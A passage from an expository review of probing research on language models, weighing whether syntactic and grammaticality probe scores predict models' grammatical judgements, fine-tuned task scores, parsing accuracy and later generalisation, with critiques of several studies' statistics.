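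Some sentences had no suitable link. In *The plays about art have alarmed Mitchell*, the verb that agrees with *plays* is *have*, but the annotation scheme attaches *plays* to *alarmed*. Agarwal and colleagues removed such cases, which left 236 and 345 of the original 1,000 pairs in the two agreement sets, and 972 and 885 in the filler–gap sets.

For every pair, they recorded whether the structural probe found the critical link and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, these two outcomes disagreed in roughly 40% to 60% of cases for most models. If the probe succeeds on a share $a$ of the pairs, the model succeeds on a share $b$, and the two are unrelated, they should disagree in this share of cases:

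$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.7$, the result is 46%, so the observed disagreement is about what we would expect on sets this hard if the probe's and the model's successes were unrelated. A low rate of disagreement would have needed the same comparison, because a probe and a model that each succeeded 95% of the time would disagree in fewer than 10% of cases even if their successes were unrelated.

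Another reason to expect a mismatch on agreement is that a GPT-style model assigns a probability to *aggravate* before reading it, using its internal states for *The prints of every vase*. The probe looks for the link between *prints* and *aggravate* in the vectors for both words, but the vector for *aggravate* doesn't exist until the model has read the verb. The probe can therefore find a link that the model computed too late to affect the probabilities of *aggravate* and *aggravates*. It could also miss the link even when the model gave the correct verb the higher probability.

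Finally, for each model, Agarwal and colleagues compared the UUAS of sentences from pairs the model got right with the UUAS of sentences from pairs it got wrong. Sentences from the correctly judged pairs had a significantly higher average UUAS for at least five models in only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets. In 41 sets, none of the 32 models showed a significant difference.

Unlike the regressions, this comparison avoids differences between model families. But it has little statistical power where models do well, because a model with 98% accuracy on 1,000 pairs leaves only 20 sentences in the second group. Sentences in a set also come from the same few templates and have similar trees, so much of the variation in UUAS may reflect vocabulary more than structure.

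### How far the negative result goes

The evidence from single links and sentences makes the negative result more persuasive than the overall regression alone would. A confounder might hide a relationship across models, but it would be surprising if the relationship were also this hard to find within individual models. At the least, UUAS poorly predicts which minimal pairs a model will get right.

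The comparison across models is hard to interpret because the outcome measure differs between architectures. Agarwal and colleagues score GPT-style models by the ordinary probability of a sentence, but score BERT-style models and T5 by a pseudo-log-likelihood, which uses the words on both sides of each word. They put both kinds of score into one regression without a separate baseline for each architecture. The listed versions of ELECTRA also learned to spot replaced words rather than to predict hidden ones, so it is unclear whether their scores mean the same as those of the other BERT-style models. An analysis of the GPT-style models alone would avoid these problems, but with 21 models a correlation would have to reach 0.43 to be significant.

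Agarwal and colleagues also go too far when they say their finding "preempts" the question of whether models use what the probes find. They did not intervene on any model. All 32 could use the encoding that the structural probe detects even if the difference between a UUAS of 70% and one of 75% has no effect on accuracy.

### Probes for grammaticality

Other researchers have trained probes to judge whether a sentence is grammatical without using its syntax tree. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. Deletion, for example, turned *They allowed this country to be credible* into *They allowed to be credible*. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the corrupted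 versions using the model's internal state at the last token. They chose the layer using held-out sentences of the same kind, so human-made grammar tests were used only in the evaluation.

They compared the probe with string probability, which is the average log probability the model assigns to the tokens in a sentence. For unpaired sentences they used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one (0.5 is guessing). The ranges below cover the 95% intervals for all six models in the study, which have 1 to 9 billion parameters.

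| Test | String probability | Grammaticality probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, minimal pairs (accuracy) | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, unpaired sentences (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, another set of grammar tests (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe's advantage is clearest for unpaired sentences. A long grammatical sentence about something unusual may be less probable than a short sentence with a common mistake, and the probe handles such cases better than string probability does. On minimal pairs, the result depends on the phenomenon. The probe scored 12 to 23 points higher on negative polarity items in all six models, but string probability was better for ellipsis and anaphor agreement in every model. String probability reached 98% or 99% on anaphor agreement, which again leaves little room for differences between models.

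The probe appears to measure something other than a cleaner version of string probability, since the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and the benchmark. The probe was also worse than string probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical, as in *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*. A regression on the models' internal states could recover 51% to 73% of the variance in string probability, but adding string probability to the probe brought no consistent improvement.

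Li and Kim reached similar conclusions with a simpler probe and 25 models. Their probe averages the internal states of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, and scores a new sentence by its position along the line between the two averages:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{gram}} - \mu_{\text{ungram}}, \qquad g(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}x)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Li and Kim fitted this probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP.

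In small models, the probe was up to 13.4 points worse than string probability at picking the grammatical sentence of a pair, but in some of the larger models it was up to 6.9 points better. The probe's advantage over string probability correlated at 0.79 with the logarithm of model size. The probe's lead that Wang and colleagues found on minimal pairs may therefore not extend to models much smaller than theirs, though Li and Kim used only the final layer and did not try to maximise accuracy.

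Li and Kim then trained probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. Accuracy should have fallen sharply if the probes relied on probability, but the largest drop in average accuracy for any model was 3.2 points. This is stronger evidence than a weak correlation that the probes track something other than probability. The separation from other properties is less complete. Probes trained on grammaticality also detected plausibility, truth or similar properties in 11% of such tests, compared with a 56% success rate in tests on other grammatical sets.

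### Why the two kinds of probe differ

These results don't contradict those of Agarwal and colleagues, because parse-tree probes and grammaticality probes measure different things. *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim* have the same dependency tree. A perfect parse-tree probe would get full marks on both, so its score couldn't show which sentence is wrong. Rejecting the second sentence also requires the information that *cats* is plural, that *annoys* is singular, and that a verb must match its subject, none of which UUAS measures.

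A grammaticality probe gives the whole sentence one score, which doesn't show which words belong together or what is wrong. The probe might respond to a general signal that something unexpected has happened, which a model could produce without building a parse tree. Li and Kim say nobody has yet established a link between the grammaticality direction and representations of syntactic structure. They suggest testing whether parse-tree probes fail on sentences that the grammaticality probe rejects.

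The grammaticality studies also test something different: whether a probe identifies grammatical sentences more accurately than the model's own probabilities do. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether models with higher probe scores have more accurate probabilities. On that question, the results from Wang and colleagues don't support probing either. Their two Gemma models had the highest probe accuracies on minimal pairs, 87% and 88%, and the lowest accuracies from string probability, 75%. OLMo-3-7B had the lowest probe accuracy and about the highest accuracy from string probability. Six models from three developers are too few to establish a pattern, but probes can evidently detect grammaticality very well even when their scores don't rank models by the accuracy of their probabilities.

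### Whether the probe or the outcome is the weak link

Agarwal and colleagues treat minimal pairs as the gold standard and blame the missing correlation on probing. There is a good case that their probes miss part of what the models encode. UUAS gives credit only for links in one annotation scheme, and a model might represent other distinctions that the scheme ignores. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for such distinctions with structural probes on 13 models. They used questions like these:

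- *What did she see him eat?*
- *What did she expect him to eat?*
- *What did she think he ate?*

In all three, the pronoun is one link away from the verb *eat* or *ate*, but the probes placed the two words further apart in the second question than in the first, and closer together in the third. This pattern held at most layers of every model. The differences were modest, about 5% to 20% of the average distance, and the sentences also differ in tense and in the form of the pronoun. Chen and Chin argue, based on further experiments, that clause structure causes the differences. If they are right, the structural probe picks up syntactic information that researchers lose when they reduce its output to a UUAS.

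String probability is an imperfect measure too. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that it also depends on how likely people are to express the message. They combine *the* or *a*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges* into eight strings, of which only *The moon emerges*, *A moon emerges* and *The moons emerge* are grammatical. People on Earth rarely talk about several moons, so *The moons emerge* has a low probability. The probability of an ungrammatical string also depends on which mistakes people tend to make. A minimal pair works much better than comparing unrelated sentences because it keeps the intended message nearly constant, but it may not remove these influences entirely. Any that remain add noise to BLiMP accuracy, and noise in either score weakens a correlation.

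A model may also encode the right answer and still give the wrong one. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested this in *Encoded but Not Decoded* with verbs that determine who performs an action. In *John told Mary to leave*, Mary leaves, while in *John promised Mary to leave*, John does. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets the first kind right and the second wrong. They tested seven models on 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, and trained linear probes to choose between the same two people.

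When asked to choose the right paraphrase, Qwen3-14B Instruct was correct for 96% of the sentences with verbs like *told* and 58% of those with verbs like *promised*. Its best probe got every sentence right. The other models also did worse on average than their best probes, though by very different amounts. Some of this gap comes from selection, because Lu and colleagues report the best result from many layers and several combinations of word vectors. With 48 sentences, the standard error from guessing is about 7 points, so the best of many useless probes could easily exceed 60%. The best probes on the two Gemma models scored 60% and 67%, which is weak evidence that those models encode the answer at all. Luck can't explain the perfect score on Qwen3-14B, where the probe found information that would have given the right answers but that the model did not use.

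## Studies in which linguistic scores do track task performance

Agarwal and colleagues found almost no relationship between syntactic probe scores and grammatical judgements, but other researchers have found linguistic scores that correlate with task scores. Most of them measured task performance after fine-tuning, during which a model can learn what it lacked when they probed it.

### Three probe scores and six fine-tuned tasks

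In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022), Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz asked whether probing could replace fine-tuning, which takes much more computing time. Fine-tuning on six GLUE tasks took about 30 hours on a GPU. Seven probing tasks took 0.7 hours on the same hardware and 1.3 hours on a CPU.

They started with five pre-trained models: RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. To get more data points, they trained the first four further on scrambled Wikipedia text and saved copies after 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps, which gave six versions of each, including the original. They did not train XLNet further because its pre-training already involves reordered text, so the total is 25 models.

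The probing tasks come from the set that Conneau and colleagues built. They cover swapped words, parse-tree depth, tense, subject number, object number, words that don't fit the sentence, and clauses in the wrong order. Seven tasks at 12 layers give 84 probe scores per model. Zhu and colleagues then predicted each fine-tuned score $y$ from three probe scores:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2 + b_3 s_3$$

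For each GLUE task, they tried every set of three probe scores and reported the one that predicted performance best. As a baseline, they ran the same regression with random numbers in place of the probe scores. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points. The baseline errors are calculated from the published errors and error reductions.

| Fine-tuned task | Error with random numbers | Error with the best three probe scores | Reduction |
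|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 5.7 | 3.3 | 42% |
| Acceptability (CoLA) | 2.2 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 2.8 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 81% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 5.4 | 1.3 | 77% |

On sentiment and QNLI, even random numbers give an error of only about one point, because the 25 models score almost the same after fine-tuning. The 81% reduction on QNLI amounts to 0.8 points.

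This baseline uses random numbers with no connection to any model, not an untrained network, so it measures only how well a regression can fit 25 scores by luck. A better fit from probe scores is evidence that they carry some information about the models, but that information could be as simple as which of the five original models each one came from.

### Choosing among 95,284 combinations

There are 84 × 83 × 82 / 6 = 95,284 ways to choose three scores from 84. With so many combinations and only 25 models, some will predict well by chance. Zhu and colleagues do not describe an equivalent search for the baseline.

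Researchers usually guard against chance fits with cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they fit a regression to 20 models and use it to predict the scores of the other five, repeating this until each group of five has been left out once. This works for a combination picked in advance. If researchers cross-validate all 95,284 combinations and report the best result, the left-out models' scores have influenced the choice of combination, so they no longer provide an independent test. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole search within each set of 20 models and using the other five only once, to test the chosen combination. Zhu and colleagues did not do this. They did notice the same kind of leak in another experiment, where they had chosen layers using all 25 models, and they left that experiment out of their later comparisons.

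The published errors may not be cross-validated, although Zhu and colleagues say they are. Adding meaningless features to a regression makes its predictions for new models worse but improves its fit to the models already in the regression. The published baseline error falls as the number of random features rises. On acceptability, it is 2.2 points with three random features and averages about 1.6 with twelve, and the other five tasks follow the same pattern. The baseline's variation between random draws also suggests that the errors were not cross-validated. It averages 5.4% of the error with three features and 14.7% with twelve, close to the 5.5% and 14.5% expected in theory if the errors came from the same 25 models that the regression was fitted to.

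If so, a fairer baseline would search 84 columns of random numbers for the best three. By a rough calculation, those three would cut the error by a third or slightly more, so the reductions of 42% and 48% on entailment and paraphrase are not much better than luck. The other four reductions are too large for luck if the 25 models are independent, but these models are mostly near-copies of one another. If most of the variation lies between the five original models, a regression on three scores is effectively fitting four parameters to five data points, and almost any three scores that differ between the originals will fit well.

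The pattern across tasks fits this explanation. Training on scrambled text lowered fine-tuned scores most on entailment and paraphrase, so versions of the same model differ most on those two tasks. The probe scores also predict performance on those two tasks worst.

Zhu and colleagues checked whether three probe scores could identify the original model. The best classifier was right 8% of the time, while always answering "RoBERTa" would be right 24% of the time, and they concluded that the scrambling had made the models sufficiently distinct. But the best of 95,284 classifiers should beat simple guessing even if the probe scores were pure noise, so a maximum of 8% suggests a fault in the test. Each fold may have left out nearly all the versions of one model, leaving the classifier with hardly any examples of the right answer to learn from.

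### Syntactic generalisation in T5

Mueller and Linzen measured syntax through behaviour instead of probes. They fine-tuned T5 models to turn statements into questions, using 100,000 examples that fit two different rules. *The dog has barked* becomes *Has the dog barked?* whether the model moves the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. The test sentences are ones where the two rules give different questions. Given *The dog that has slept can bark*, a model that follows the structure starts its question with *Can*, and one that follows word order starts with *Has*. The score is the share of test outputs that start with the right verb.

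They compared this score with results that other researchers had published for the same models. The table gives rank correlations.

| Compared with | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 0.57 | below 0.1 |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 0.34 | above 0.1 |
| Word prediction (perplexity with the sign reversed) | 0.67 | below 0.05 |
| Number of parameters | 0.58 | below 0.05 |

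A correlation of 0.57 with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1 implies that only about ten to twelve models were tested. The syntactic score correlates most strongly with word prediction, the broadest of the measures, so the score may mostly reflect how good a model is overall.

The score is also about as closely related to model size as it is to SuperGLUE. This is not peculiar to T5. In their review, Graichen and colleagues found that larger models, and models with more training data, generally do better on BLiMP. They also found that models rank in much the same order whichever grammatical phenomenon the test covers. If size correlated with SuperGLUE at 0.8 among the T5 models, the partial correlation between syntax and SuperGLUE would be only 0.22:

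$$\frac{0.57 - 0.58 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.58^2)(1-0.8^2)}} \approx 0.22$$

Mueller and Linzen say that their correlations do not show that syntactic ability causes better performance. The correlations also do not show whether syntax can be decoded from the models' internal states, which the study did not examine. A model could encode parse trees clearly before fine-tuning and still learn the word-order rule, because both that rule and the syntactic one fit the training examples.

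### Ranking models for parsing

A probe should be most likely to predict performance when the task is to produce the same structure that the probe measures. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank tested this with dependency parsing in nine languages in *Sort by Structure* (2022). They probed 46 model-language pairs, then fine-tuned each model as a full parser on the same sentences.

Their probe extends Hewitt and Manning's with a second matrix, which predicts the type of link between each word and its head. The word most likely to be the root determines the direction of every link. They scored the resulting complete parse by labelled attachment score (LAS), the share of words with both the right head and the right type of link. The probe and the parser therefore use the same sentences and annotation scheme, and are scored the same way. The parser's task is to produce the tree, so a model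 that already encodes it has an obvious advantage.

The probe had at most 190,000 trainable parameters and took about 15 minutes to train, while the full parser had up to 583 million and took an hour. By Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' measure, the probe picked the better of two parsers 79% of the time. The Pearson correlation between the probe's scores and the full parser's was only 0.32, because of one multilingual model, RemBERT. Without RemBERT, the correlation rises to 0.78 and the success rate to 89%. In Hebrew, RemBERT had the lowest labeled attachment score of the four models tested when probed (11.6), but the highest after fine-tuning (90.5). It was the best parser in four of the nine languages.

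RemBERT might encode trees in a form that a linear probe can't detect. To test this, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained a full non-linear parser on the internal states of the three multilingual models while keeping the models' weights fixed. RemBERT still did worse than the other two in almost every language, scoring 52 in Hebrew against 60 and 69. It therefore seems to encode less about parse trees before fine-tuning and to gain more from it. The researchers suspect that its unusual handling of word embeddings is the cause, but RemBERT is also deeper and larger than most of the others, and one model isn't enough to tell which difference matters.

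The 79% also overstates how much the probe helps with an actual choice. It pools all nine languages, so the probe gets credit for detecting that some languages are harder to parse than others. Someone building a Hebrew parser needs to compare models for Hebrew. Counting only pairs of models for the same language, and leaving out ties, the published scores show that the probe picked the better parser in 54 of 94 pairs, or 57%. Without RemBERT it was right in 42 of 58, or 72%. (These counts treat all pairs equally, while the published measure gives more weight to the top of the ranking.)

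Another way to judge the probe is to measure how far the parser it chooses falls short of the best one available. The table shows this gap, averaged over the nine languages.

| How to choose the model | Average shortfall in LAS |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.9 |
| Highest probe score | 0.6 |
| Most parameters (always RemBERT) | 0.4 |

Choosing with the probe gave the best parser, or a tie for the best, only in Arabic and Finnish, but the chosen parser was never more than 1.4 points below the best. This is a worthwhile improvement on choosing at random. Picking the largest model did slightly better and needed no probe, but that rule may not hold elsewhere because the evidence covers only nine languages and one winning model.

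### Predicting without explaining

A probe score can be useful for choosing a model without explaining why the model performs well, as results from Zhu and colleagues illustrate. They repeated their search with probes trained on 400 sentences per class instead of 1,200. The average reduction in error was 68%, compared with 66% in the first search, but only two of the 18 probe scores selected for the six tasks were selected again. For duplicate questions, the first search chose tree depth at layer 6 and tense at layers 8 and 12, while the second chose tense at layer 3 and swapped words at layers 4 and 8. The two sets of scores predict performance about equally well on average, but anyone who treated them as the knowledge behind good performance would explain the same models in two different ways.

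More recent work often trains probes to predict task performance itself rather than a linguistic property. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a partly trained model would answer a question correctly. On OLMo3-7B, their best probe cut evaluation time from 47 minutes to three. It had an average AUC of 0.79 over six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, compared with 0.58 for a linear probe. A developer can use such a probe to monitor training without knowing which abilities it detects.

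Liu, Lun and colleagues added random noise to the model's weights, and its average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe predicted a fall only from 0.52 to 0.46. It still ranked the questions well (AUC 0.76), perhaps because hard questions stay hard for a damaged model. So the probe had learned a good deal about which questions the model gets right, but much less about how damage to the model affects its answers.

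In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also predict performance from a model's internal states. They use sparse autoencoder features to estimate, before fine-tuning, how much the model's performance will change in other subject areas. Their estimates correlate above 0.7 with the actual changes.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, held out whole model families to test a method that predicts how a model will respond to further training. They give the model four short bursts of standard training and measure how its abilities change. They developed the method on three families and fixed their predictions for a fourth, GLM-4-9B, before looking at its results. The two versions of the method had mean squared errors 72% and 78% lower than predictions based on the model's current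 abilities. But one version predicted the wrong direction for the effect of science training at all 27 GLM checkpoints, an error that tests on the families used to develop the method might not have revealed.

### Facts that a model can build on

The strongest recent correlation between a probe score and later performance concerns facts rather than syntax. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become *crab* and Asia *zebra*. They fine-tuned a model on some places, such as Paris with the answer *crab*, and tested it on others, such as Munich. They never told the model that the animals stood for continents, so it could get Munich right only by building on what it had already learned.

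Before fine-tuning, they had trained a linear probe to read the original answer from the model's internal state for each place. They did this for 70 relations in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within every model, the relations the probe read best also tended to generalise best, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the number of answers, the number of training examples, how common the subjects are in text and how well the model could recall the original facts.

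This design avoids the main problems with the 25-model regression. Each data point is a relation within one model, so differences in model size or family can't produce the correlation. Mehri and Schütze fixed the probe's settings in advance, used nested cross-validation to choose the layer, and kept the test subjects out of both the probe and the fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment on one model with new random labels gave correlations of 0.92 and 0.93.

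The fine-tuned models' wrong answers also matched the probe's top answers more often than chance. A model that labels Munich *zebra*, for example, has in effect put Munich in Asia. The probe's top three answers for a subject accounted for 21.5% of such mistakes, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. The pre-trained model's own top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. A general difference between easy and hard relations would not explain the overlap with the probe.

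As with parsing, the probe and the task are closely matched, since both have to sort places into the same groups under different names. Mehri and Schütze also did not change how readable a relation was while keeping everything else the same. Places on one continent may appear in similar contexts in the training text, which could make the relation easier both for a probe to read and for fine-tuning to extend.

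## Changing the training and measuring both scores

Two finished models usually differ in many ways, such as size, training text and tokeniser, so comparing them doesn't show which difference produced the gap in their scores. Researchers who train the models themselves can change one thing, keep the rest the same, and measure both the probe and task scores. Any difference in scores beyond the usual variation between training runs must come from that change.

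A change in training may still affect the two scores for different reasons. Better training text could improve both a model's encoding of syntax and its knowledge of facts, and perhaps only the facts help with the task. The most informative results are therefore often those in which one score changes and the other doesn't. If researchers make tense useless for a task and a probe still finds tense just as easily, they can't use the probe score to tell how much the task depends on tense.

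### Training data in which a property cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They looked at three properties: the tense of the main verb, the number of its subject and the number of its object. For each property, they kept only the pairs in which both sentences had one chosen value, such as past tense, so that the property couldn't help a model choose between the three answers. Of the 392,702 training pairs, this left 69,652 for tense, 102,452 for subject number and 43,178 for object number. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on the same number of unfiltered pairs.

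All four encoders start from GloVe word vectors. The simplest adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The other three are LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions and differ in how they combine their states into one vector. The table gives probing accuracy, in per cent, for encoders trained on ordinary pairs and for encoders trained on filtered pairs. Guessing gives 50%.

| Encoder | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
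|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| LSTM, average state | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, highest value in each dimension | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Filtering lowered probing accuracy by 0.8 points on average, and by at most 2.6. The probe can't have achieved its high scores by memorising words, because the words that determine the label in its test sentences never appeared in its training data.

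Ravichander and colleagues labelled the sentences for the filter with automatic rules, which agreed with the probing dataset's own labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so some pairs probably had the wrong tense or number. But if the encoders had encoded only useful properties, removing most of a property's usefulness should have lowered the probe scores by much more than a point.

The word vectors mattered far more than the filter. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the encoders on the full dataset but started from random word vectors instead of GloVe, probing accuracy on tense fell by 12 to 24 points and accuracy on the inference task fell by 5 to 7. Across these eight encoders, four with GloVe and four without, the two accuracies correlate at 0.67. Because GloVe vectors raise both scores, someone who had only the finished encoders could mistake this correlation for evidence that knowing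 about tense helps with inference. Among the four encoders with GloVe, the correlation is −0.46.

Ravichander and colleagues then combined the two changes, training encoders with random word vectors on the filtered pairs. Probing accuracy was between 61% and 71%, again within two points of the matching encoders trained on ordinary pairs. They conclude that models encode properties incidentally, even when the task doesn't require them. But these scores may not come from training. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, quote scores of 63.8%, 67.4% and 63.7% for an untrained BERT on the three properties. BERT has a different architecture, so the comparison is rough, but measuring how much the inference task added would require an untrained version of the same encoders.

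In real text, a property that seems useless may still be related to something useful. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also made up a task in which they controlled everything. Each "sentence" is a string of the letters *a* and *b*, and the second string follows from the first if both start with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* somewhere after the first letter of some strings, following one of four rules:

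| Where *c* appears | How it relates to the task |
|---|---|
| In a random half of the strings | Pure noise |
| In first strings that start with *a* | Related to the input but not to the answer |
| In any string that starts with *a* | A partial clue |
| In both strings whenever the second follows from the first | A complete giveaway |

A probe could detect *c* well above chance in all four cases, including the one where *c* was pure noise. Shrinking the encoder's state from 600 units to 10 made *c* harder to detect but left task accuracy about the same. A large state apparently has room for information the task doesn't need, and nothing in the training forces the network to discard it. This may describe the result better than saying the model learned to encode *c*, since untrained LSTMs also retain traces of their input.

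### Five pre-training objectives

Alajrami and Aletras pre-trained BERT models on the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia with five different objectives. Two of the objectives seem to require knowledge of language: predicting hidden words, as in ordinary BERT training, and spotting words that have been moved or replaced. In two much stranger objectives, the model predicts either the first character of a hidden word or the remainder when the numerical codes of the word's characters are added up and divided by five. A person could hardly guess that remainder from context. In the fifth, the model predicts which of five labels has been randomly assigned to each hidden word.

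The table shows the results for the largest models. The three probing columns give the best layer's accuracy on the syntactic tasks from Conneau and colleagues' set. CoLA, the acceptability task in GLUE, is scored by a correlation, here multiplied by 100.

| What the model predicts | Probe: tree depth | Probe: main phrases | Probe: swapped words | CoLA | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word | 41.5 | 76.9 | 86.5 | 52.8 | 79.8 |
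| Moved or replaced words | 45.2 | 83.6 | 91.3 | 55.8 | 79.8 |
| First character | 43.4 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 44.5 | 76.7 |
| Remainder of character codes | 43.3 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 42.0 | 75.2 |
| Random label | 39.6 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 15.1 | 56.4 |
| Nothing (untrained BERT) | 29.8 | 55.2 | 50.1 | – | – |

Alajrami and Aletras expected the strange objectives to do much worse, and were surprised at how close the scores in the first four rows are. They suggest that the training data and the size of the model matter more than the objective. Their results support this only weakly. All the models had the same data, so the experiment didn't test its effect. Using the smallest model instead of the largest lowered the hidden-word objective's GLUE score by 5.1 points, about as much as the 4.6-point difference between the hidden-word and character-code objectives.

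Those 4.6 points are also hard to attribute to syntax. The character-code model did better than the hidden-word model on tree depth and main phrases, yet it was almost 11 points worse on CoLA, the GLUE task closest to grammar. Across all five objectives, accuracy on the main-phrases probe correlates with the GLUE average at 0.83, but the correlation drops to −0.21 without the random-label model, which is far behind on both. The swapped-words probe matches the GLUE ranking much better, but one of the five models was trained to detect moved words, which is a very similar task.

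Syntax could therefore partly explain why a usefully trained model beats one trained on random labels, but the two tree-related probes can't explain the differences between the four useful objectives. However, the probes read only the vector for a marker placed at the start of each text, so they would miss any further syntax that a model encodes in the vectors for individual words.

The random labels harmed smaller models less. The medium-sized one scored 69.3 on GLUE, only 7 points below the hidden-word model of the same size, and its probe for tense was just as accurate. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that models mainly learn from pre-training which words occur together, but it is unclear how they could learn even that from random labels.

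Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, changed the training text instead of the objective, which gives a different impression of how much word co-occurrence explains. They trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 on text from which they had removed either syntactic cues or co-occurrence information. Removing syntactic cues did more damage to the models' representations of verbs, especially mental-state verbs, while distorting co-occurrence did more damage to those of nouns. How much syntax matters to a model's representations thus depends on the kind of word, which an average over a broad benchmark would hide.

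### When a model learns what

Researchers can also save copies of one model at many points in its training and give every copy the same tests. *Probing Across Time* did this for RoBERTa, using 62 checkpoints from a run of one million updates. It used linear probes to test for linguistic properties such as parts of speech and dependency links. It used the model's own predictions to test performance on BLiMP's minimal pairs and on questions about facts, common sense and simple reasoning. It also fine-tuned 14 of the checkpoints on eight benchmarks.

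The table shows how much of the pre-training it took to reach 97% of the best score.

| Test | Share of pre-training needed |
|---|---|
| CoLA, after fine-tuning | 16% |
| Linear probes for linguistic properties | 20% |
| Sentiment, after fine-tuning | 32% |
| BLiMP | 36% |
| Most tests of facts and common sense | More than 50% |

Many reasoning abilities never developed. At the end of training, the model was no better than guessing at comparing the sizes of objects. Scores on some benchmarks designed to require common sense kept improving until late in training. These included the Winograd schemas, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Abilities developed in the same general order when the training text consisted only of Wikipedia, only of news or only of stories. Tripling the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes made little difference, while adding news and stories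 improved every kind of score.

If a model keeps improving on the Winograd schemas after its scores on the linguistic probes have levelled off, rising probe scores can't explain the later gains. Those gains might still depend on linguistic knowledge the model already has. Probe scores can also level off because the test has become too easy to register further improvement.

The 97% threshold also doesn't account for where a score started. A score that rises from 80% to 90% passes the threshold at 87.3%, after about three quarters of its improvement, while one that rises from 10% to 90% passes only after about 97% of its improvement. Some of the differences between rows may therefore reflect starting points more than learning speed.

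### A model that writes programs

Natural text makes it hard to say exactly what a model should represent. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used a small programming language instead. Its five commands move a robot forward on an eight-by-eight grid, turn it left, turn it right, make it put down a marker and make it pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each training text showed five starting grids, each with the grid that the program produced from it, followed by the program itself. They trained a 350-million-parameter model only to predict the next token, and the training texts never showed the intermediate grids.

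For each test, Jin and Rinard gave the model five new pairs of starting and final grids and had it write a program. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs were correct for all five pairs. They also trained probes on the model's internal states. After each command the model wrote, the probes predicted which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting position and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. The overall probe score is the geometric mean of the accuracies for these three predictions.

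During the second half of training, the probe score rose with the share of correct programs. A linear fit on the linear probe's scores explained 90% of the variance in the share of correct programs. For probes with one and two hidden layers, the figures were 89% and 82%.

In the first half of training, a probe score could be high for a trivial reason. About a fifth of the way through, the model answered every problem with the same program, which consisted of nine commands to pick up a marker. That program never moves the robot, so a probe can easily predict where the robot is. Probe scores in this phase were often high, while only about 10% of the programs were correct. Jin and Rinard therefore left the first half of training out of their regressions.

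### Why two rising curves correlate

A strong correlation between two scores during training is weak evidence that one ability depends on the other. Nearly everything a model can do improves with training, and any two scores that rise steadily will correlate, whatever makes them rise, as a child's height and vocabulary do. If both scores rise in a straight line, the correlation is exactly 1.

The invented scores below come from five evenly spaced checkpoints of one model:

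| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 52 | 60 | 66 | 73 | 79 |
| Task score | 10 | 18 | 35 | 60 | 88 |
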